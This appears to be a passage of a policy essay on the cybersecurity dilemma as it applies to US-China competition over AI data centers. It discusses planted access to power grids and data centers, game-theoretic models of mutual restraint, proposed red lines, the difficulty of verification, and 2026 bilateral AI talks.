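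A leading country could also reduce the pressure by slowing down. If halting its largest training run during a crisis cut its chance of success before the next period from 50 percent to 10 percent, the holder's threshold would rise from 0.18 to about 0.39. The holder would have to believe that the run had stopped, and its access to the data center might be its best way to check.

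## Whether one side's access leads the other to plant its own

A government that finds a rival's hackers in its power grid can remove them and improve its security. It can also break into the rival's grid so that it can threaten sabotage in return. If governments usually do both, hidden access will tend to spread, and two countries could end up with access to each other's AI data centers without either having planned an attack.

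### Buchanan's argument

The political scientist Ben Buchanan calls this problem the cybersecurity dilemma, a version of the security dilemma for computer networks. *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, a summary of his 2017 book, sets out the argument in three steps.

A government that wants the option of seriously damaging a network in a war usually has to break in well before the war, even if it wants the option only as a deterrent, because the attack takes a long time to prepare. Its hackers have to get into the target's systems, learn how they work and adapt their code to them, sometimes testing it on a replica. A country can build a missile at home and decide later where to aim it, but hackers can't easily use code adapted to one target against another.

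Defenders also gain from breaking into computers, because they can see which attacks a rival is preparing. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden describe how the NSA got into computers that Chinese hackers were using for their own intrusions. The agency learned whom the hackers had attacked, whom they planned to attack next and what tools they used.

Finally, the victim of an intrusion can't tell whether it is defensive or offensive. Even a defensive intruder has at least as much access as hackers needed to erase computers at Sony and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Buchanan expects leaders to guess the intruder's purpose based on how much they trust the other country, how important the network is and how dangerous they think hacking is in general. If they guess wrong, two countries that mean each other no harm can still come into conflict.

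*The Security Dilemma of Cyberspace* (Kello, 2017), a review of the book, explains why this may be worse than an ordinary arms race. Governments have usually been able to count a rival's weapons even when they doubted its intentions. With hacking, they know the rival has weapons but not how powerful those weapons are or where they are aimed. The only good way to find out is to break into the rival's networks, which gives the rival the same worry.

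The argument applies easily to AI. An American agency might break into a Chinese AI company just to find out how close it was to superintelligence. If the company discovered the intrusion, Beijing could reasonably fear sabotage and look for a way into an American data center.

### Whether states would do it anyway

The main criticism appears in *Roundtable 10-6* (Nye, Kollars and colleagues, 2018), a set of reviews with a reply from Buchanan. The reviewer Rebecca Slayton argues that states rarely break into foreign networks just to protect their own. The United States and Israel sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment to keep Iran from building a bomb. Chinese hackers stole industrial secrets to help China's economy and sometimes its military. Neither campaign depended on what the victim's hackers were doing.

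Slayton also points to domestic interests. Officials who warn that attackers have the advantage are often asking for more money and authority to attack, and security companies sell more when customers are afraid. Both interests can push a country to expand its hacking regardless of what its rival does.

China also has reasons to seek access to American infrastructure that would remain even if the United States had no access to Chinese networks. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy Fundamentally Misunderstands China’s Threat* argues that Chinese hacking serves core national interests, including the ability to constrain American decisions in a future confrontation. An article in War on the Rocks adds that intrusions could let China disrupt American forces from a safe distance.

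Another reviewer, Jon Lindsay, accepts that states keep breaking into each other's networks but doubts that this makes war more likely. Failed sabotage can expose methods an agency also uses for spying, so an agency that values the intelligence has a reason to avoid sabotage. Lindsay also thinks that a country that discovers deep intrusions might make concessions, because it has learned that it would do badly in a war. During the Cold War, each superpower learned from spying what the other cared about, and spying may have replaced more dangerous contests.

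Buchanan replies that leaders act on what they believe, and that they have misread intrusions before. In 1998 top American officials feared that break-ins at military networks were preparation for a crippling attack by Saddam Hussein's hackers. The culprits were three teenagers and a 20-year-old, who did it for fun. The case is good evidence that officials can mistake an intruder's purpose, but it doesn't show that they respond by planting access of their own.

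Evidence that one side's access leads the other to plant its own is limited. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), which examines whether the United States and China could mistake spying for preparation to attack, calls its findings tentative. Sources on the Chinese side are scarce, and by 2020 the two countries had not had a military crisis since developing offensive cyber capabilities in the mid-2000s.

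Buchanan and Slayton could both be partly right. A state might start planting access for its own reasons and plant more after finding a rival's. The practical question is how much of this planting would stop if the rival stopped planting its own.

### The American plan against Iran

Mazetti and Sanger (2016), in *US had cyberattack plan if Iran nuclear dispute led to conflict*, described Nitro Zeus, an American plan to disable Iran's air defenses, communications and crucial parts of its power grid if nuclear diplomacy failed and a war began. At its height, the planning involved thousands of people and cost tens of millions of dollars. American hackers placed implants in Iranian networks years before anyone knew whether war would come, as Buchanan predicts in his first step.

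The reason for the plan fits Slayton's view better. White House officials thought that Israel might well bomb Iran's nuclear sites and draw the United States into the fighting, and President Obama's aides wanted to give him an option short of full-scale war. The story does not mention any Iranian access to the American grid as a motive. The plan's end was also tied to the nuclear dispute, since the United States shelved it after Iran carried out the 2015 nuclear deal.

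More recently, Iran-backed hackers have attacked American infrastructure. *Changing China's Cyber Calculus* (Ferren, 2026) says that at least 12 states reported attacks on water and wastewater utilities in July 2026, and that some operators lost control of equipment and water pressure. In September the campaign reportedly spread to electricity and telephone networks. The war between the two countries this year would be enough to explain the attacks, though Iran could be copying what the United States once prepared to do to it.

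### American code in Russia's grid

The Russian case offers more support for Buchanan. In June 2019 the New York Times reported that the United States had placed potentially crippling malware in Russia's electric grid. The story, which Gulf News reprinted as *US buries digital land mines to menace Russia’s power grid*, cites current and former officials who called the operation partly a warning to Moscow and partly preparation for a possible war. Supporters said the operation was overdue after years of Russian intrusions into American power plants, pipelines and water supplies. Cyber Command, which conducts the US military's hacking operations, also wanted a deterrent in case Russia tried to black out key states during the 2020 election.

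In this case, people inside the government cited a rival's intrusions as a reason for planting access. But it is unclear which side started, so each government could describe its own access as a response to the other's. American agencies had been putting reconnaissance tools in Russian grid controls since at least 2012, and American officials began uncovering one of the main Russian groups at about the same time.

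Obama had also faced Russian intrusions into American infrastructure and was reluctant to respond in kind. He feared that American infrastructure was more vulnerable than Russia's, and intelligence officials did not want to expose their best tools. By 2019 the president had changed, the head of Cyber Command had told the Senate that adversaries "don't fear us", and a 2018 law let the defense secretary approve such operations without the president. Russian intrusions gave both administrations a reason to respond in kind, but the decision also depended on who was in office and what the law allowed.

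How far the malware got is uncertain. President Trump publicly denied the story, according to Security Affairs' *NYT Report*. National Security Council officials declined to comment but told the newspaper they had no security objection to the story's details. The reporters thought this might mean Washington wanted Russia to notice. The Internet Governance Project wrote that placing destructive code in the grid would go beyond the earlier surveillance, and asked whether it was really preparation for war. The story does not cover how Russia reacted, so we can't tell from it whether American access led to more Russian access.

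### China's accusations against the United States

China says the United States does the same things it accuses China of doing. In October 2025, the Ministry of State Security said it had solid evidence that the NSA had infiltrated the National Time Service Center, which provides China's standard time. Power grids, telephone networks and financial markets all need accurate time, so a hacker who could alter it might disrupt many systems at once.

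On August 27, 2026, China's foreign ministry went further and said that the NSA had pre-positioned the ability to disrupt the center. Feng (2026) reported the statement in *China rejects US cyber smear; experts, firms expose persistent US APT attacks* for Global Times, a state-run newspaper. The statement came one day after US authorities announced that they had seized internet domains used by the Chinese hacking group QTFY. CNA's *China rejects US hacking claims* (2026) also reports the exchange, in which China warned the US against "smearing" it.

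Feng's article offers little that an outsider could check. An unnamed expert describes two hacking groups said to come from the United States. The Chinese security company 360 says it detected several major attacks in 2025 by North American groups on Chinese infrastructure, mainly in energy, telecommunications, transport and timekeeping. The article does not name the companies attacked or explain how investigators distinguished sabotage from spying. China's foreign ministry says Washington has never responded to the claim about the time center.

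The general accusation is still plausible, since American officials described placing implants in Iran. *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium* (Healey and Snyder, 2026) also mentions parts of the US military gaining access to critical Chinese infrastructure to prepare for war. It presents this as an ordinary activity and gives no specific case. Jason Healey has twice worked on cyber policy in the White House, so the remark carries some weight, but it doesn't prove a particular intrusion.

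One of the two groups, which the expert calls NightEagle, reportedly targets Chinese companies that develop AI and large language models. Of these accusations, this one comes closest to involving AI infrastructure. But the expert says NightEagle mainly steals information, and the article contains no accusation that it is preparing to shut anything down.

It is also hard to say whether American access caused Chinese access. Rick Ledgett, a former deputy director of the NSA, says in The Cipher Brief's *The Looming Chinese Cyber Threat in the U.S* that China has been working on access to American infrastructure for at least 15 years. That puts the start no later than 2011, well before newspapers described Nitro Zeus and before Beijing complained about its time center. But Chinese leaders may have found American hackers in their networks much earlier and kept quiet, so the order of public announcements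 is weak evidence of who acted first. Planning for a war over Taiwan would also explain the timing without any American provocation.

### Matching behavior and its causes

Two countries can plant access in each other's infrastructure without either causing the other to do it. Both may be preparing for the same war, both may have agencies that want bigger budgets, or one may copy a method because it works, not because it feels threatened. In April 2024 Major General Lorna Mahlock, then commander of the US Cyber National Mission Force, said that other groups were already using Volt Typhoon's techniques (Demarest (2024), in *Volt Typhoon hacks likely to inspire copycats, CNMF’s Mahlock says*). Those groups were presumably not reacting to the discovery of Chinese hackers in their own networks.

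To show that one side's access led the other to plant its own, an investigator would need evidence that the second side's leaders learned of the first intrusion before ordering theirs, cited it as their reason, and would otherwise have held back. In the Russian case, anonymous officials provided evidence that leaders cited the first intrusion as their reason. Obama's restraint suggests that discovering an intrusion is not enough to make a leader order one in return. The Iranian and Chinese cases provide almost no evidence on any of the three points.

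A state can also respond to something its rival did not do. Healey and Snyder cite the US intelligence finding that Vladimir Putin interfered in the 2016 American election partly because he thought Washington was behind the Panama Papers leak and the Olympic doping scandal. If leaders respond to attacks they wrongly blame on a rival, a timeline of real intrusions will leave out some of their motives.

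On this evidence, discovering a rival's access probably makes a government somewhat more willing to plant its own and gives officials who already wanted to do so a better argument. A government planning for a major war would probably plant access anyway.

### What American officials have said since 2025

Since 2025 American officials have argued for more offensive hacking largely by pointing to China. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, noted in November that senior Trump administration officials had repeatedly called for expanded offensive capabilities to impose greater consequences on Chinese hackers. The national cyber strategy of March 2026 made a similar commitment. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's Cyber Strategy Falls Short on China* reports that the strategy has only four pages of substance and that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross described it as a high-level statement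 of intent.

Healey and Snyder quote a Pentagon official saying that the United States "must dominate the cyber domain". Previous Cyber Command chiefs came from signals intelligence, and Healey and Snyder think the appointment of one from special operations makes the command more inclined to act.

None of these statements openly calls for planting access in Chinese power grids or data centers. Ferren, Segal and Doshi recommend in *The Cyber Gap* that the United States hack Chinese campaigns and the infrastructure that supports them, along with using sanctions, export controls and better defenses. Attacking a hacking group's servers is very different from planting access in a city's electricity supply. But a government that promises to retaliate needs some way to do it, and Chinese planners would be unwise to assume that American hackers will leave civilian systems alone.

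### When restraint can last

A simple game shows what two governments would need in order to hold back. Suppose each decides every year whether to plant access in the other's AI infrastructure. The payoffs are invented:

| | Rival holds back | Rival plants |
|---|---|---|
| **Government holds back** | 3 | 1 |
| **Government plants** | 4 | 2 |

In any single year, each government does better by planting sabotage access, whatever the other does. But both do better if neither plants it than if both do, since each gets 3 rather than 2.

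The threat of a response can make restraint worthwhile. Suppose a government that plants access gets away with it for *k* years. The other side then finds it, plants its own, and neither ever goes back to restraint. Let δ be the discount factor (today's value of a gain of 1 next year). Holding back forever is worth

3 / (1 − δ)

Planting gives 4 a year for *k* years and 2 a year after that, which is worth

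(4 − 2δᵏ) / (1 − δ)

Restraint is at least as good if 3 ≥ 4 − 2δᵏ, or

δᵏ ≥ 0.5

If the other side finds the access after one year, a discount factor of 0.5 is enough. If it takes five years, which is how long some of Volt Typhoon's access went undetected, the discount factor must be at least 0.87. Discovery may also depend partly on luck. With a one-in-five chance each year, discovery takes five years on average, and the minimum is slightly lower, at 0.83.

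The discount factor depends partly on whether leaders expect the arrangement to last. A government that cares about the future as much as the present, but sees a 10 percent chance each year that war will end the arrangement, has a discount factor of 0.9 and would hold back even if discovery took five years. If it came to put that chance at 20 percent, its discount factor would fall to 0.8, and it would start planting access. Restraint would therefore tend to fail as relations worsened.

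The requirement also depends on a government's payoff from planting alone. If that payoff is T, the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ (T − 3) / (T − 2). The table lists the lowest discount factor at which restraint holds.

| Value of planting alone | Found after 1 year | Found after 5 years | Found after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 (access could do little harm) | 0.17 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| 4 (basic game) | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
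| 10 (access could decide an AI race) | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

A government that believed superintelligence was near would be in the last row, where restraint is very hard to keep up. Backup power and spare sites would move it toward the first row. Restraint is also easier when the target is an AI company that finds intruders within weeks than when it is a small utility that takes years, so an understanding about data centers might hold even if one about power grids did not.

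These results depend on both sides preferring mutual restraint to mutual planting, and Slayton's criticism gives a reason to doubt that they do. Suppose Beijing thinks access to American infrastructure would be so useful in a war over Taiwan that it values mutual planting at 3.5 and mutual restraint at 3. An American threat to plant access in return would then not deter Beijing, however patient it was or however quickly Washington found the hackers. Washington would have to threaten something else or make the access less useful.

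False alarms could also end the arrangement. If each year brought a 10 percent chance that one side would mistake a spy or an accident for planted sabotage access, the arrangement would have only a 35 percent chance of lasting ten years. A more forgiving rule, such as responding for one year and then stopping, would help the arrangement survive mistakes but would also reduce the penalty for cheating.

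If the United States and China are right about each other, both may already have planted sabotage access in the other's power grid. Neither could then get the other to stop by threatening to plant its own, because both would already have done so. They would have to find a way to stop at the same time.

### Whether constant contact leads to limits

The American strategists Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett expect limits to develop through the contest itself. Their cyber persistence theory holds that networks keep states' hackers in constant contact, so a state that holds back gives the initiative to its rivals. They argue that a state should instead keep disrupting its rivals' operations. Each side would then learn what the other will tolerate, and the two would reach a tacit understanding about limits.

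Cyber Command adopted a version of this idea, called persistent engagement, about eight years ago. Healey and Snyder have several objections:

- The rivals want different things. Russia wants to destabilize the West, and China wants foreign technology and a credible threat against American infrastructure, so they have no common idea of where the limits should be.
- Each side regards its own moves as acceptable and the other's as treacherous. In Robert Axelrod's well-known experiment with repeated games, the winning strategy answered each betrayal with one of its own. That requires players to recognize a betrayal when they see one.
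- A government does not act as one player. The military might hold back from an attack while prosecutors indict hackers and another agency breaks into something else, and Beijing could take all of it as a single campaign.

Healey and Snyder also distinguish a contest in which neither side expects to dominate from one in which both hope to. Each side may hold back out of ordinary prudence in the first kind, but both take greater risks in the second because losing has serious consequences. They think cyber persistence theory leans toward the first kind, while American policy has moved toward the second. A race to superintelligence would presumably be an extreme example of the second kind.

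Healey and Snyder find no obvious fall in attacks by foreign states after eight years of the policy. This is a fair test, since the policy promised stability, but it isn't conclusive, because attacks might have increased even more without it. Supporters could also point out that no Chinese hacker is known to have caused a blackout in the United States. Healey and Snyder answer that great powers have avoided attacking each other directly by any means, so the calm may have little to do with cyber policy.

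The record is more consistent with a tacit limit on using access than with one on planting it. This is unsurprising, because a state can learn where a limit is only from moves that both sides can see. A blackout is obvious and invites a response, but a stolen password may go unnoticed for five years, and during that time neither side learns what the other will tolerate.

Healey and Snyder are more hopeful about diplomacy. They credit years of American pressure with a steep drop in Chinese theft of trade secrets during the Obama administration, a drop that the security company FireEye confirmed. Giving up that theft may have been easier for China than giving up access it might need in a war.

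### Rules against planting access

In 2015 a UN group of government experts, including Americans, Russians and Chinese, agreed on a voluntary norm against damaging critical infrastructure in peacetime. All UN members have since endorsed it. But the norm concerns damage, so a state could plant access, leave it unused and claim to have complied.

*Cyber Redlines and China* (Vish, 2026), which the Institute for Security and Technology published in May as Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing, proposes a way to close this gap. It urges the United States to declare that it will no longer tolerate access to systems that have no espionage value and could only be useful for harming civilians. Having such access would be enough to cross the line, so American officials would not have to prove what the hackers intended, which is usually the hardest thing to prove.

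Vish wants penalties short of force, which Washington reserves for hacking that amounts to an armed attack. The United States might enforce a ban on goods made with forced labor more strictly, or try harder to intercept sanctioned oil bound for China. Vish says the penalties should be public and easy to turn on and off, but admits that threats of this kind have failed before. In 2021 President Biden warned Russia to stop sheltering ransomware gangs, but the invasion of Ukraine soon took priority and the promised penalties did not follow.

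The proposal makes a demand of China without offering to remove American access from Chinese infrastructure. If Beijing believes its own accusations, it is unlikely to accept a rule that binds only China. A mutual rule would have a better chance, but Washington would have to give up options its military may value.

The servers of an AI data center would fall outside Vish's red line because they hold model weights and research worth stealing, so an intruder caught there could claim to be spying rather than preparing sabotage. The line would work better for cooling controls, backup power and the local substation, which hold few secrets beyond how much power the site uses. Governments might more easily accept a rule that put those systems off limits but left the servers open to ordinary spying, because they would give up less than under a ban on all intrusion.

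Dual use is a bigger obstacle, because a company can train a commercial model in a building one month and use the same chips to analyze satellite images for the military the next. A rival's generals would want to keep such a building on their target list. The same is true of a substation that supplies both a data center and a military base. The two governments could exchange lists of protected sites, but each side could learn from a short list where the other's most important AI work was. A list of every data center above a certain size would reveal less, though it would also protect more sites that the military uses.

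Supporters of MAIM might not want such a rule, because it would forbid the covert sabotage that MAIM relies on as a step before missile strikes.

### Checking that nobody is there

Arms control inspectors can count missiles and measure uranium. Kello points out that computer code has almost no mass, which makes it far harder to verify an agreement on cyber weapons. An agreement covering access through stolen passwords would be harder still to verify, since there may be no code to find.

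CSIS's *Why China Is Now a Peer Competitor to the United States* concludes that the United States and its allies can't see even their own networks well enough to be sure which systems China could disrupt.

Suppose there is an even chance that a site contains a foothold, and a search finds 80 percent of the footholds that exist. If the search finds nothing, the chance that one is still there falls from 50 percent to about 17 percent. That might be acceptable for one site. But if 20 such sites all passed the same search, and their chances were independent, there would be about a 97 percent chance that at least one still contained a foothold.

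To look properly for American footholds in a joint inspection, Chinese inspectors would need to know the network's layout and which accounts could control it, which is the information an attacker would most want. The rival could instead hand over a list of its footholds, but nobody could be sure the list was complete.

After the Iran nuclear deal, Herb Lin, a cyber policy researcher at Stanford, asked what had become of the American implants in Iran (*What Do We Do In the Aftermath of a Planned Cyberattack*, 2016). He doubted that the United States had told Iran where they were. He thought it more likely that Washington had erased them, and most likely that it had left them in place. The deal provided for inspections of Iran's nuclear sites, but Iran had no comparable way to check whether the American hackers had gone.

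Banning only the use of access would be easier to check, but both sides could still attack, so it would do little to reduce the fear that Buchanan describes.

### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The two governments discussed AI several times in 2026, but public accounts of their meetings mention no limit on planted access. After a three-day summit in Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold an AI dialogue in November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their militaries and communicating during them, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The Chinese statement gave few details. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) notes that the summit left many of the hardest questions unresolved, from Taiwan to competition over technology.

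The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" rather than artificial intelligence, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The name change does not restrict what either side may do to the other's data centers.

The incident channel could help if a data center failed during a crisis and one government wanted to ask the other whether it was responsible, but it may not cover such a case. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it as a way for each side to warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. By mid-November neither government had said publicly what would trigger a warning, who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

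When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The mood was friendly, but disputes over AI chips and export controls continued (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). The two governments might still have discussed hacking in private, as they did in Geneva in 2024. A private promise to stay out of each other's data centers would be as hard to verify as a public one, and the companies that run the data centers would not know about it.
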